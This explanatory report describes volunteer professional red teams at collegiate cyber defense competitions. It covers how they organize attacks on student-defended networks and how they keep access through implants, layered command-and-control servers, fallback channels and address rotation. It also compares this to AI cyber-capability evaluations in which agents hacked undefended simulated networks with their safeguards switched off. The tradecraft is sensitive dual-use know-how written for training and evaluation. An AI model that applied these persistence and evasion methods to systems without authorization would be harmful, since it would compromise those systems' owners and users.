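# Volunteer professional red teams in collegiate cyber defense competitions as model adversaries

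## What the red team is for in a collegiate defense competition

The Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC) is a yearly contest for American college students. Each team takes over the computer network of a fictional company and tries to keep it running while professional hackers attack it. The University of Texas at San Antonio ran the first one in April 2005, for five schools and 40 students, through its Center for Infrastructure Assurance and Security (CIAS). By 2019, CIAS counted 241 schools and 2,880 students.

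The red team's members are volunteers. Most of them break into networks for a living, with the owners' permission, and they give up a weekend or more each spring to attack networks defended by students. They attack every team and can't win anything themselves, but the students' scores depend partly on how well they do it.

### How the competition works

People in the field call the format "inherit and defend." Each team of up to eight students takes over an identical copy of a small company with 50 or more users and seven to ten servers, including a website, a mail server and an online shop. The students built none of it, and its builders deliberately left it in bad shape. National CyberWatch Center's *Preparing for the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC)*, a guide for new teams, warns of outdated software and backdoors already in place when the students arrive. In past years, teams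 have also found keyboards set to foreign languages and the wrong cables.

Teams earn points from scored services and injects, each worth roughly half of the available total, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of NCCDC, the national final. An automatic program checks each team's website, mail server and other services throughout the event, and the team earns points whenever a service responds correctly. For a web server, the program fetches a page and compares it with the page it expects, so a server that is running but returns the wrong page doesn't earn points. Injects are business tasks with deadlines, set by the company's pretend management. A team might have to write a policy on social networking, move the shop to another server without taking it offline, or install an intrusion detector in under two hours.

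Teams lose points for long outages, for asking the organizers to restore a machine, and for letting the red team in. At the 2012 final, a team lost 50 points for six failed checks in a row on one service, and another 50 for each further six. A team therefore can't keep the red team out by unplugging everything, because the outages would lose it the contest.

The two sides play under different rules of engagement. Students may not attack anything outside their own network, and under NCCDC's *Rules and Requirements* (2025), a team that tries is immediately disqualified. Their coach may not advise them until the event ends. The red team may delete files and stop services, but the National CyberWatch Center's guide bars it from targeting the organizers' central equipment or flooding the network with traffic.

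In CCDC, the students are the blue team, and the groups other than attackers and defenders also have colors. The black team builds and runs the network. The white team judges and, at some events, hands out the injects. The gold team handles support and communications. The orange team plays customers and employees, and SWCCDC's *What is CCDC?* cautions that some of them may "not be who they say they are." This report calls these four teams the organizers.

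SWCCDC, the Southwest regional, has a typical season. A half-day remote qualifier in February picks eight teams for a three-day event in Tulsa in March, and the winner goes on to the national final in April. Ten regional winners competed in the 2026 final. The organizers held it online, according to UT San Antonio's *Students from the College of AI, Cyber and Computing identify strengths* (2026), and play lasted two days, according to Dakota State University's *DSU wins National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition title* (2026). Part of the red team worked from a Las Vegas hotel. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes seven security veterans in a 60th-floor suite there, breaking into a network in San Antonio.

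*NCCDC Nationals 2026*, by a first-year member who writes as qweary (2026), put the red team at roughly 30 people, who worked in small groups that each attacked one blue team. Some volunteers return for many years. Evan Anderson, who founded the national red team with David Cowen in the competition's second year, wrote in Security Intelligence in 2024 that he had been on it for almost 20 years. Companies also provide volunteers. Nightwing, a sponsor, supplied more than 20 for the 2025 final, some of them attackers, according to CIAS's *University of California, Irvine wins Alamo Cup*.

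### One machine, broken into twice

The red team's weekend work is easiest to follow on a single machine. The machine here is imaginary, but the events come from an account on the Cobalt Strike (2015) blog by Raphael Mudge, who built the attack software of that name and volunteered at several national finals.

A blue team inherits a mail server that still has its default administrator password. Within a minute of the start, a red team operator (a volunteer who works inside the target networks) has logged in with it. Keeping that access is harder because the students will change the password as soon as they get to it, so the operator needs another way back in.

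The operator therefore leaves an implant, a piece of software that lets the red team return. The implant starts again whenever the server restarts, so it is a form of persistence, which is any way for an intruder to keep access after a reboot, a password change or a partial clean-up. An extra user account or a quietly altered setting can also provide persistence.

An implant is useful only if it can receive instructions. This one periodically contacts a server the red team runs to check for them, then sends nothing until the next check. Those servers and the channels that lead to them are the red team's command and control.

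The operator then begins post-exploitation, which is whatever an intruder does after getting in. Here that means copying the customer database, moving from the mail server to the web server and shutting down the mail. The operator uses a second program for this, which is busier and easier to spot than the first.

The students spot the busy program, kill it, change the password and go back to their injects. Five minutes later the operator is in again, because the implant is still there and has fetched a fresh copy of the program. The students acted before they understood how the intruder was getting back in, which Mudge calls the "whack-a-mole mindset."

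Then the operator wrecks the server. The students aren't too worried, because the day before they saved a snapshot, a copy of the machine that they can restore. They restore it and the mail comes back, but so does the implant, which was already on the server when they saved the snapshot. The operator wrecks the server again. By Mudge's account, this could go on for about four hours on the second day of a national final.

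Students can respond to an implant in two ways, both with drawbacks. Restoring a snapshot from before the event removes the implant, but it also brings back the old password and erases a day of work. Mudge would take that risk if it didn't forfeit points already earned, since the red team is usually too busy to repeat its first break-in quickly. Students can also study the network traffic, work out how the implant reaches the red team, and block that connection, which probably prevents the operator from harming the machine.

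### A force majeure

Students who have had a weekend like this tend to conclude that the red team always wins. Dan Borges, a security engineer who serves on the red team at the Western Regional (WRCCDC), heard this often enough to object. In *Red Teaming at WRCCDC 2016* (2016), he wrote that the red team isn't competing and is instead "a force majeure of the game," the legal term for a disaster that excuses people from their obligations under a contract. "Natural disasters do not win or lose," he wrote, and the students' task is to recover as well as they can.

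If that is right, the number of machines the red team takes down is a poor measure of how well it did its job. Its members have years of experience and prepared tools, while the students first see their network that morning. The National CyberWatch Center's guide states that the game favors the red team in order to test students under stress. A red team that tried to do as much damage as possible could probably disable all ten teams' networks by midday, leaving the organizers no way to rank them. The volunteers at CyberForce, a similar contest that the US Department of Energy sponsors, work on the same understanding. One of their leaders wrote for DomainTools that the red team doesn't get to "win," and that too much damage too early in the day could spoil the event.

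The comparison with the weather is limited because a red team, unlike a storm, can pick its targets. In the same post, Borges wrote that when the chance came to take all the teams down, the red team "did our part in evening the playing field" on service uptime, sometimes by destroying machines outright. That decision affected the standings. Mudge says even more frankly in the Cobalt Strike post that nobody in the red team's room wants the blue team they are attacking to win. "Force majeure" seems best read as a rule the volunteers try, with some effort, to hold themselves to.

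### Opponent, examiner and teacher

The effort is needed because the volunteers are doing three jobs at once.

The red team is the students' opponent. NCCDC lists its goals as getting in, stealing sensitive data and then disrupting the business. If the red team didn't seriously pursue those goals, the students would have nothing to defend against.

Red team members are also examiners. Teams lose points for intrusions, and points decide who goes to the final, so a team that draws a gentler attacker has an unfair advantage. Mudge wrote that when he ran the opening attack, his first priority was to check that the red team had got into every network in the same way, though a real attacker would have no reason to do this.

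Red team members are also teachers. In an interview published by Kennesaw State University (2017), Andy Green, an information security lecturer there, called an "educational mindset" the most important attribute of a red team. Students will always get compromised, he said, and the event isn't about "burning boxes." Mudge gives similar advice in Cobalt Strike's *CCDC Red Teams Ten Tips to Maximize Success*, which recommends deciding what experience the students should have and organizing the red team around that. Otherwise, he warns, the volunteers will chase whatever target looks easy.

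The red team's jobs as opponent, examiner and teacher often fit together, but sometimes they conflict. For example, a blue team's website and mail may have been down for an hour on the second afternoon, while the red team holds every administrator password. As an opponent, the operator should keep the services down, because the penalty for an outage grows the longer it lasts. Cowen, who captained the national red team in 2013, called this an important red team strategy. As an examiner, the operator has no reason to continue, because a second hour of outage would lower the team's ranking without showing anything new about its skill. As a teacher, the operator should back off, let the students rebuild, and then break in again by the same route so that the students have a chance to find it.

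In CyberForce's early years, according to Kandy Phan of Sandia National Laboratories, red teams concentrated on whichever students they could already hack. Phan (2020) called this "beating a dead horse" in *Dispelling Myths of Red/Blue Cyber Competition Through Metrics*. His site later had its attackers evaluate the blue teams instead of trying to beat them, and required them to keep records.

Those records showed the opposite problem. In 2019 the attackers never got into the systems of a fifth of the teams. The winners told Phan that they had enjoyed the scoring but thought the event was poor for learning. Another team that had kept everyone out asked the red team to come back afterwards and run all its attacks with the defenses lowered, so that they could see what an intrusion looks like. Phan thought the average teams benefited most, since they had gaps for the attackers to use and enough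 skill to respond. CyberForce was easier to defend than a CCDC final, with five machines per team and about eight hours of attack, so the one-in-five figure won't apply there, but students at a CCDC final probably also learn most from an attacker they can nearly handle.

### A model adversary

A red team like this is a model adversary, a stand-in for real intruders used to train or assess defenders, much as a mouse stands in for a patient in biology. In Cobalt Strike's *2015's Red Team Tradecraft*, Mudge described his paid work as playing a "representative adversary in a compressed time frame," fitting months of a real campaign into weeks or days, usually to train and assess a company's security staff. *CTF for education* (Lyu, Dotson and colleagues, 2026) gives CCDC's volunteers much the same role, simulating real attacks so that students can practice against live opponents.

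The red team stands in for real attackers, and how it should behave depends on whether the competition is meant to train students or measure their skill. For training, it can be unrealistic where that helps, for instance by leaving a trail that students have some hope of following. For measurement, it has to treat every team alike and resemble real attackers closely enough that a good score indicates skill outside the competition.

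These competitions are of particular interest to people who test AI systems for hacking ability, because AI agents now get very far in their usual test. The test puts an agent (a language model that plans and carries out actions on computers through tools) into a simulated company network to see how far it gets. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that those two OpenAI models broke through the institute's hardest network in every run they completed, even though nobody had deliberately planted a way in. The models had no human help, and their cyber safeguards were switched off.

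Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out that nobody was defending the network. The AI Security Institute had raised the same limitation in April, when an earlier model got through an easier network. Its simulations had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so the simulated networks were easier targets than many real companies. Without defenders to catch it, an attacker doesn't need to be careful or quiet. On the imaginary mail server, getting in took a minute and a default password. Everything after that depended on what the students noticed and how they responded, which a test without defenders leaves out.

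CCDC's volunteer red teams have been attacking defended networks for two decades. Their experience gives some indication of how skilled human attackers fare when defenders are trying to remove them, and AI agents could be tested under the same conditions. A few AI agents already took part in 2026, both attacking and defending. The contest has an obvious weakness as a benchmark because the defenders are students, working on a network that the organizers broke before they arrived.

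## Dividing the volunteers among the student teams

A red team attacking ten networks at once must first decide who will attack which network. Its options depend on how many volunteers turn up and how skilled they are, and both vary widely.

### Who volunteers

The professionals on the national red team include Jack McKenna, a lead engineer on a Fortune 50 company's red team who also leads the red team at the Southeast regional, according to Florida Tech's *Jack McKenna*. Some volunteers are former competitors, such as Chris Fischer, who won the national title twice and has also served on the national red team, according to Florida Tech's *Chris Fischer*.

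The regionals draw on a wider pool of volunteers. Siemandel (2024), in *Guard members assist with Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition*, counted 12 soldiers from the Washington Army National Guard at the Pacific Rim regional. Some were attackers, and others were officials or phoned the students with invented problems. Qweary (2026), whose paid job at the time was locksmithing, mentions eight advanced cybersecurity students on the Western Regional's red team in *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals*.

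Competitions seem to recruit volunteers largely through personal contacts. NCCDC opens some volunteer positions to the public and ties others to sponsorship levels, and it may ask for a résumé and an interview. The Southwest regional (SWCCDC) has a web form for volunteers but asks anyone interested in the red team to get in touch directly. Qweary joined through a veteran who goes by Egyp7, and the invitation to the 2026 national final came late. Qweary (2026) writes in *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* that someone asked on April 13 about keeping April 23 to 26 free, and that the invitation followed on April 19 and the login on April 22.

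CyberForce requires its red team volunteers to pass a short hacking test before they can take part (CyberForce Competition, *Red Volunteer*, 2024). In return, it offers them continuing education credits (CyberForce Competition, *Volunteer Opportunities*).

NCCDC rules bar coaches from joining the red team at any event. A student who is competing can't take any role at another region's event in the same season, and anyone who has previously volunteered needs the regional director's approval before competing. Otherwise, a student could learn the red team's methods by volunteering in March and use that knowledge to defend against them in April.

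### Why they come

Cyber Advisors' *CCDC 2023* (2024) collects accounts from several penetration testers who attacked student teams in Minnesota. One wanted to give back to the profession. Another enjoyed the hacking and was humbled by how much the other attackers knew. A third had competed as a student more than a decade earlier and had met people through CCDC who helped with finding a first security job. One of the testers wrote ransomware that locked a team's computers until the students handed over their left shoes, which would be hard to do in paid work. The accounts come from a security company's blog, so their warmth is to be expected, but the mixture of duty, curiosity and fun is believable.

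Other motives are more practical. A Guard officer told Siemandel that the Pacific Rim event was "a great recruiting event." Qweary reported that several people at the Western Regional offered to help find a full-time red team job.

Mudge had volunteered since 2008, and he wrote on the Cobalt Strike blog (2013) that from 2011 he also came "with an agenda of exercising my tools, testing improvements, and getting new ideas." In 2011 the Mid-Atlantic red team shared its access to student machines through Armitage, his earlier program, according to Tenable's *Mid-Atlantic CCDC* (2011). His company later supplied Cobalt Strike licenses to regional and national red teams through their leads. By his count, 15 of the 20 attackers at the 2013 final used Cobalt Strike, and 12 of them used nothing else.

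This concern is easy to overstate, because someone testing attack software needs capable opponents who keep trying to remove it, and students learn from that kind of contest. But the commercial interest does affect what students face, since 12 of the 20 attackers in 2013 used one vendor's product. Mudge seems to have seen the problem. He later advised red team leads not to force one toolset on their volunteers, or to choose one other than his if they insisted.

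### Everyone attacks everyone

In 2013 Mudge described the regionals as generally "a free for all," and the Western Regional still worked that way in 2026. Any operator could attack any blue team, while the red team lead called for increased or reduced pressure on particular teams as the event went on.

The arrangement spreads skill evenly because every blue team faces the same people, and an expert can use their best idea against all of them. In 2026 the organizers connected a control panel with lights and sirens to each team's network to represent a hydroelectric plant. Mubix, a well-known operator, wrote a script that set off all the panels at once, except those that students had unplugged, accepting the loss of points.

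Attention is harder to divide among the teams. At the 2023 state qualifier for Minnesota and Indiana, the red team wrote down what it did to each team, but its notes contained nothing against one that had been offline for most of the day. The tester who described the event for Cyber Advisors suspected that the students had locked down their own systems too tightly. They appear to have spent the day without an opponent, and in a free-for-all no particular operator is responsible for noticing that.

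Operators also get in one another's way. If one is quietly copying files from a server and another, who doesn't know this, fills the screen with cartoons, the students investigate and both operators lose their access. Feedback is worse too, because each volunteer ends the weekend knowing only a little about each team. After the 2013 season, Mudge wrote in another Cobalt Strike (2013) post that specific feedback for each team "is not easy."

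Red team volunteers are less likely to get in one another's way if they divide the work by function, since specialists target different machines. In his tips for leads on the Cobalt Strike blog, Mudge suggested one group for websites, another for Windows machines and another for wireless networks, if the aim is to show students a variety of attacks. The Northeast regional's red team had a similar arrangement in 2019. In Hurricane Labs' *NECCDC 2019* (2019), a volunteer describes specializing in Linux and in Splunk, a program for searching logs. The specialists helped one another regain access after students removed the more obvious intrusions. Each student team still has to piece together its feedback from several people.

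### When there aren't enough attackers

A free-for-all is the only option when there are too few volunteers to assign at least one to each blue team. One invitational event in 2026 had 45 blue teams and, by qweary's account, 8 to 12 people on the red team.

If ten operators work there for eight hours, they have 4,800 operator-minutes in total, and an even split gives each blue team about 107. With eight operators the share falls to 85, and with 12 it rises to 128. If three operators instead spend 16 hours over two days on a single team, that team gets 2,880 operator-minutes, 27 times the share with ten operators. The working hours are assumptions, but no plausible change to them would make the two amounts equal.

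Eight students defending for eight hours put in 3,840 minutes, about 36 times the 107 minutes of attacker time at the invitational. Against the three operators, the students have less than three times as many minutes as the attackers. If a network has ten servers, 107 minutes allows less than 11 minutes per server for the whole day, and an operator needs some of that time to remember what happened on the network an hour earlier.

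Student-run contests have the same shortage. Fyrworx4, in *Red vs. Blue*, described a fall 2024 event that had five or six attackers for about 12 teams because most of the designated red team was at another competition that day.

| Event | Red team | Blue teams | Operators per blue team | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National final, 2013 | 20 | 10 | 2, assigned | Cobalt Strike |
| National final, 2026 | About 30 | 11, one of them AI agents | 2 to 4, assigned | Qweary |
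| Western Regional, 2026 | About 30 over two days | 9, one of them AI agents | About 3, shared | Qweary |
| Student-run event, 2024 | 5 or 6 | About 12 | About 0.5, shared | Fyrworx4 |
| Invitational, 2026 | 8 to 12 | 45 | About 0.2, shared | Qweary |

The Western Regional had more volunteers per student team than the 2013 final did, so a free-for-all doesn't necessarily leave each team with few attackers. However, the regional's 30 volunteers may not all have been present at the same time.

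These figures measure human attention. Software can try a default password on 45 networks nearly as easily as on ten, so even a small red team can get into every network during the opening attack, and it can probably take services down on all of them too. But it can't follow up, and an operator with 11 minutes per server would probably miss openings like these two. At the 2026 final, qweary was checking a machine's command history for traces of the red team's own work and found that a student had typed in the name and password of a new administrator account, which the red team used for much of the event. In 2013, Mudge's opponents moved their website from Windows to Linux and unknowingly took a backdoor with them, which let him into the new server too.

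A thinly spread red team also can't respond quickly when students remove its access, and it can't tell them much afterwards. Qweary admitted lacking the "skills, tooling, or mental capacity" to keep track of so many changing machines at the invitational, and thought that a log kept by AI agents would have solved the problem. Thin coverage is a bigger problem for anyone using the event to measure skill, because they can't tell whether a team with no break-ins after the first hour defended itself well or wasn't attacked again.

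### A cell for each blue team

The national red team has enough people to split into small groups called cells, one for each blue team. Each cell had two operators in 2013, two or three in 2015, and two to four in 2026, with one of them in charge. In 2013 operators could still act against other blue teams, but they had to concentrate on their assigned team and not disrupt other cells.

Each cell divides its work as it likes. At the 2016 final, Borges and Alex Levinson alone faced eight students. Borges took the Windows machines, Levinson took the Linux ones, and both worked on web applications and the most important servers, according to Borges's blog post *Red Teaming at NCCDC 2016* (Nexus Decode, 2016). Ten years later, qweary's cell had four people. In the last hours of the event, Egyp7 directed, one operator supplied the others with working logins, another planted the markers that prove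 a break-in, and qweary ran AI agents along several routes into the network.

With cells, every blue team has someone assigned to attack it, and most of the possible collisions are between two or three people who are already talking to each other. The students also get better feedback, because two operators who have spent a whole event inside one network know its defenders' habits well. In his Cobalt Strike (2015) post, Mudge urged students to track down their cell afterwards and "extract as much information from them as you can."

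The cells compete with one another and share discoveries, which is useful because an attack that one cell finds can then reach all ten student teams. When one cell steals a database and its blue team loses points, Mudge wrote, every other cell stops what it is doing and goes after the same data. In 2013, an operator named Matt Weeks found a backdoor that the organizers had planted on an internal machine, and the other cells then looked for it in the networks they were assigned.

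The weakness of the arrangement is that a cell can lose its last way into its blue team's network. If the students clean up thoroughly, two or three skilled volunteers may have nothing to do, and the students may have an easier afternoon than their defense alone would have earned them.

### Cells with a shared-access team

A shared-access team solves this problem by keeping a way into every blue network and handing it to whichever cell needs it. Mudge recommended that the same team also run the opening attack. At nationals, its operators were nicknamed "shell sherpas" (a shell is a command line on somebody else's machine). By 2015, the national red team was combining cells with shared access.

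Pacific Rim did the same in 2017, under the name "meta team." In *Red Teaming for Pacific Rim CCDC 2017*, Dimmock (2017) describes serving on the meta team for Windows machines while also working in a cell with two colleagues. The team managed more than 100 connections to compromised machines at any moment, so even tasks that took little time on each one were worth automating. It reserved one server for networks where the red team had lost all other access. Everyday attacks went through other servers, which the students were more likely to notice and block.

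This arrangement gives the red team the steadiest coverage of the three, since a cell that loses its foothold can ask for another. It probably improves the feedback too, because the shared-access team can compare how ten groups of students dealt with the same implants, while a cell knows only its own opponents. But it leaves fewer operators to attack particular student teams, unless those who maintain access do both jobs, as Dimmock did. The shared-access operators also work on machines that belong, in effect, to another cell. Mudge made only small changes to the Unix machines in 2013 because he didn't want to interfere with his colleagues' work.

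### Does the draw decide the result?

When Mudge described the national system to his girlfriend in 2013, she objected that it wasn't fair because some team might get the less skilled attackers. Students have had the same worry, and Mudge answered it in his 2013 and 2015 posts.

He pointed first to how the cells are staffed. Whoever assigns them thinks carefully about who should work together, and each cell's lead has done well at an earlier national final and could handle a blue team alone if necessary. That guarantees a minimum of competence, though operators can still differ a good deal above that minimum. It doesn't equalize the size of the cells, which ranged from two people to four in 2026, so one student team could face twice as many attackers as another.

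His other two answers concern access. All the blue teams start with the same implants and unwanted changes on their machines, and a cell that gets locked out can go to the shell sherpas. In practice, no cell loses a network for good until the students have found everything the red team left there. This prevents the worst case, in which a weak cell loses its access on the first morning and its blue team faces little pressure from then on.

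Even with equal access, some cells do more damage than others. Once the red team was in, Mudge wrote, the rest "was up to each individual cell." Under the 2013 scoring, an administrator-level break-in counted only once for each distinct method, so a cell that could think of five methods would take more points from its students than a cell that could think of two. Sharing discoveries narrows that gap if the other cells have time to try them.

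Mudge considered the 2013 final the fairest CCDC event he had seen, but he was judging his own team's work. Qweary's experience in 2026 offers a little more evidence of fairness, though it isn't conclusive because it covers a single cell with a famous lead. Qweary's cell included a newcomer, and the student team it attacked finished sixth of ten. The organizers accepted reports from the cell worth more than 2,500 points, which qweary placed "right about in the middle" of the red team.

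Each cell meets only one blue team, so if that team loses a lot of points, it's impossible to tell from one event's results whether the attackers were unusually good or the defenders unusually poor. Comparing the same operators' records against different opponents could separate the two explanations. This comparison ought to be possible, because by 2018 the red team's scoring system was keeping each member's points from one competition to the next, according to Nexus Decode's *Red Teaming at NCCDC 2018* (2018).

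Mudge's reply seems good enough for training, where students need a capable opponent more than they need the same opponent as every other team. It is less convincing when a small difference in score decides a podium place. A free-for-all wouldn't necessarily be fairer, because results would then depend on which teams happened to catch the red team's attention instead of which drew a strong cell. A lead who deliberately puts more pressure on the teams that are doing well will also push their scores closer to everyone else's.

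### Staying out of each other's way

A red team needs a coordinator however it divides the work. At the Pacific Rim regional in 2016, the captain, Chris Nickerson, filled this role. Borges recalled in Nexus Decode's *Red Teaming at PRCCDC 2016* (2016) that the volunteers held calls before the event, wrote down procedures and met again during setup. Borges attacked remotely and somewhat regretted it, because communication in the room sounded strong.

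Red teams have mostly used ordinary software for chat and notes. Mudge built a chatroom into his own products but conceded that he had never seen it become a red team's main place to share information. People preferred IRC, an old text-chat system, and Etherpad, a shared document editor. The 2026 national red team used Discord. Borges noted in *Red Teaming at WRCCDC 2016* that by that year's Western Regional, the volunteers also had a server with a profile of each blue team, where an operator could look up earlier results instead of asking around. Two years later, the national red team had a shared page showing which networks it could still access and which blue teams needed more attention.

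Network addresses caused trouble. Every machine on a network needs its own address, and if two operators choose the same one, their connections and those of any implants that report to it interfere with each other. At the 2013 final, Cowen gave each operator a separate block of addresses shortly before the start. Red teams later tracked reservations in a spreadsheet, which Borges called "annoying" in Nexus Decode's *The Importance of CCDC Red Team Tooling* (2017). Levinson eventually wrote a program that assigned addresses automatically and could still list at the end who had used which.

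The rule against disturbing another cell's access depends more on courtesy. An operator who enters another cell's network may overwrite an implant there or alert students who hadn't noticed anything, and qweary found that attacks across cells were "incredibly rare" in 2026 for that reason. Separate equipment helps. In 2013, operators attacking eight of the ten blue teams worked through a single server of Mudge's. He later advised giving each cell its own server, with two more for the shared-access team, and never running the whole red team through one.

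## Preparing shared tools for keeping access

A red team's servers are useful only while its software on the students' machines still contacts them. Maintaining that contact is difficult largely because of the number of machines and students involved. Ten student networks with seven to ten servers each have 70 to 100 machines in total, and eight students on each network are looking for the red team's software to delete. Two or three operators per network can't break in again after every deletion, and often they would have no way to, because students close the easy openings early. Mudge wrote in Cobalt Strike's *National CCDC Red Team Fair and Balanced* (2013) that once students have patched their machines and put up a firewall, a red team without access probably won't get any.

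Before the event, volunteers therefore build software designed to survive the students' cleaning. A malware analyst who attacked student networks in Michigan described one homemade attempt in LevelBlue's *Mimicking Attackers*. The analyst considered persistence "half the battle" and started work about two weeks ahead. The software put two versions of the same remote-control program on each Windows machine, plus a third program that kept both in place. Only one version was active at a time, and if the students deleted it, another took over.

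On the day, the software needed a component that the students' machines lacked, so error messages appeared on their screens. A couple of teams installed the component, but still no machine connected to the analyst's servers. The servers were on the internet, and the student networks had no internet connection. The copies of the software protected one another from deletion, but they all depended on the same route out of the network. By the time the connection worked, most teams had reverted to a snapshot, and only a couple of implants ever connected.

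### Loud tools and quiet ones

Experienced red teams do their daily work through one program and keep a separate, quiet implant for getting back in. They expect to lose the first program because it contacts a server almost constantly, so a student who lists the machine's network connections will probably see it.

According to Cobalt Strike, Mudge wrote an early quiet implant, Raven, for the 2012 season, and it became the prototype of Beacon, the implant in his commercial product. Each check-in is so brief that students have only a moment to notice the connection. Mudge called these implants "a lifeline" in his 2015 advice to finalists on the Cobalt Strike blog.

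Mudge spent most of the 2013 Western Regional looking after the implants, according to his account in Cobalt Strike's *WRCCDC A Red Team Members Perspective* (2013). When colleagues needed access to a machine, he had its implant open a working session for them. A student might then notice that Notepad, a text editor, was connected to an unfamiliar address, and might kill the program and block the address. The red team then loses one session and perhaps one server, but keeps the implant, which uses a different address. Mudge still told students to remove anything obvious, since they can't know whether it is the last foothold of the red team cell assigned to them.

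In his conference talk *Writing malware while the blue team is staring at you*, Mubix (2016) recommended having several ways back into each machine, including some that reinstall the others. He also wanted every machine to be easy to break into again if the students found all of these, and he suggested wasting the students' time with false command-and-control traffic.

Red teamers were still using decoys in 2026. At the Western Regional, Qweary put a conspicuous extra account on every machine belonging to the AI blue team, hoping that the team would remove it and feel falsely secure. The AI agents reported finding the account. Qweary's less obvious persistence seems to have survived, though that is the attacker's own assessment.

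### Separate servers and several ways out

If the loud program and the quiet implant connect to the same server, students who block one also cut off the other. Mudge acknowledged a version of this flaw in his 2013 software. Each copy contained a short list of addresses and tried one a minute until it could download the rest of the implant. Students who searched any copy for readable text would have found the addresses, and blocking those addresses would also have disabled his other backdoors that used them to start up.

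His general advice for long operations, also on the Cobalt Strike blog, is to divide servers into three roles. Long-haul servers receive only infrequent connections from persistent implants. Staging servers hold access to machines that operators expect to need soon, and post-exploitation servers handle the live work. Operators pass access from long-haul to staging to post-exploitation servers, and never back to a long-haul server. Students who trace a live session then find a server that the red team can do without. Because every connection to a long-haul server comes from an implant that is supposed to restart by itself, a machine that goes silent is either down or its persistence has failed.

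Mudge suggested that long-haul implants check in about once every 24 hours, which would mean about two calls in a two-day contest. Mubix found the default persistence of Empire, another public attack program, too slow for a 48-hour event. CCDC implants therefore have to call more often, which gives students more chances to catch them than a patient intruder would.

The everyday and last-resort servers at the 2017 Pacific Rim regional were a simpler version of this scheme. Dimmock and colleagues guessed that students would "block and move on" without investigating where an attack came from, so they left out the relay machines that professionals often place in front of a server to hide it. They did give their internet servers names related to the competition to make the traffic stand out less, and they added a spare everyday server during the event in case students blocked the others.

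An implant also needs more than one way to send messages, as the Michigan analyst discovered. At the 2014 national final, one volunteer brought a backdoor that first tried a direct connection to the red team, then ordinary web traffic, then DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses. If all three failed, it read its instructions from a shared Google document. Mudge admitted a year later that he had no good way for students to stop that last method.

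### Blocked addresses and "gaming the game"

Many students skipped the tracing and blocked the red team's addresses. This worked well because few people use a competition network. Mubix noted that besides the students and their attackers, there are only the organizers who sometimes play customers, and he considered blending in "virtually impossible." Each side also works from its own range of addresses, so students soon learn which range the attacks come from. They can treat nearly every stranger as an attacker, which a real online shop can't do.

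Borges called this "gaming the game," meaning a defense that works only because the competition network is artificial. On Nexus Decode in 2017, he gave the example of watching the traffic and banning any connection that looked unusual, which he conceded had been very successful. He and Levinson wanted something closer to the internet, where scans come from everywhere and banning each source is hopeless.

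Levinson's first answer was Borg, a group of machines that the red team used at the 2016 Western Regional. Operators sent it a task through a chat bot. One machine carried out the task, then moved to a new address after checking that it was free. As Borges explained in *Red Teaming at WRCCDC 2016*, the red team was tired of students blocking its scanners. Blocking an address achieved little against Borg because the next task would come from another one.

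DOOBY, which assigned addresses to operators, also let them change addresses quickly. GRID was a layer of relays in front of the red team's servers. Students who traced an implant learned the address of a relay, while the server controlling it stayed hidden. Implants could also have long lists of backup addresses, so students would have to reverse-engineer the software to find out where it might connect next.

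In 2018 another operator, Lucas, combined Borg with an automatic scanner and gave the results to every cell. According to *Offensive perspective*, a chapter of Borges's 2021 Packt book, the national red team was still using this method, with disposable scanners that changed address between scans, and it compared results over time to see which services had opened or closed.

Nearly all the evidence that these tools worked comes from the people who built them. The closest comparison is the 2016 Pacific Rim regional, where Borges and Levinson had no Borg and only a few servers. Borges wrote on Nexus Decode that students blocked them effectively, but the two kept getting in by working from machines they already controlled inside the network. Changing addresses probably helped the red team scan from outside more than it helped them keep the access they had.

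It isn't always obvious what counts as gaming. When Mudge rented servers from Amazon, some students blocked every address in Amazon's cloud. He wrote on the Cobalt Strike blog that this was "outside the spirit of the competition," though he left the ruling to the organizers. A reasonable test is whether a real company could do the same and stay in business. A company probably couldn't block all of Amazon's cloud, because so many legitimate services run there, but it could stop a mail server from opening connections it never needs.

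Borg and GRID don't help the red team when students allow only the few connections their servers require, because the number of addresses the red team has then makes no difference. Borges had seen this at the 2016 final. He wrote on Nexus Decode that restricting access to trusted machines worked much better than blocking attackers one by one, and that firewall rules eventually "killed much of our persistence." The tools made blocking individual attackers less effective without weakening the better defense, which seems right for a red team that is supposed to teach.

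The red team took advantage of the artificial setting too. At the same final, Borges controlled Windows machines through an ordinary program that IT departments use to manage many computers at once. The students investigated it, then let it run for much of the event. Unlike administrators who had worked at the company for years, they were apparently unsure whether it had come with the network.

### One installer for everybody's implants

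Red team members bring their own implants, and pooling them gives every cell more ways to regain access. At first this took a lot of manual work. In *Intro to Using GScript for Red Teams* (2018), Borges recalls that volunteers sent their implants and installation notes to one colleague, who wrote them all into a single installer for Linux and similar systems. This meant a rush just as the event began. The group then tried a shared folder that combined whatever people put into it, and later a written list of instructions for each implant.

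By the 2016 Western Regional there was also a Windows installer, which Borges compared to a cluster bomb. The installer was a script, a readable list of instructions, so students who recovered a copy had an inventory of what to remove, and some began to work through it. Borges spent part of the next year turning the scripts into compiled programs, which are much harder to read. In *Red Teaming at WRCCDC 2017* (2017), he explained that the installer added five programs and made more than 40 visible changes to a machine, so it should still be "very easy to detect." He wanted the students to find it and then have to analyze it.

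Mubix was less hopeful about students taking software apart. In his 2016 talk, he said they rarely did it and that it was usually a waste of time in a 48-hour contest, and he suggested leaving tempting files around to lure them into it. Borges's approach offers more to students with a day to spare, but few have one during a competition. The analysis may be more useful afterwards, if students can keep a copy of the software.

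Bundling also created technical problems. The 2016 installers didn't work on some older or unusual machines, and implants by different authors could conflict, for instance by using the same file name or startup method.

The red team's solution in 2018 was a set of bundles called "genesis." Each contributor wrote a short script describing how to install and start an implant, and Borges compiled the scripts and implants into one program for each operating system. He found clashes while preparing the bundles, before they reached the students' machines. He wrote on Nexus Decode that he packed more than seven implants for Windows and five for Linux, and every cell at that year's final used the bundles.

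The program that made the bundles was Gscript, short for Genesis Scripting Engine. Levinson and Borges (2018) presented it at the hacker conference DEF CON that August, in *I'll See Your Missile and Raise You A MIRV*. They argued that attackers had already automated breaking in and the implants, but still lacked a good general tool for the step between them, installing persistence. The *Gscript* code is public, so students can study it before they compete.

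### Knowing what access is left

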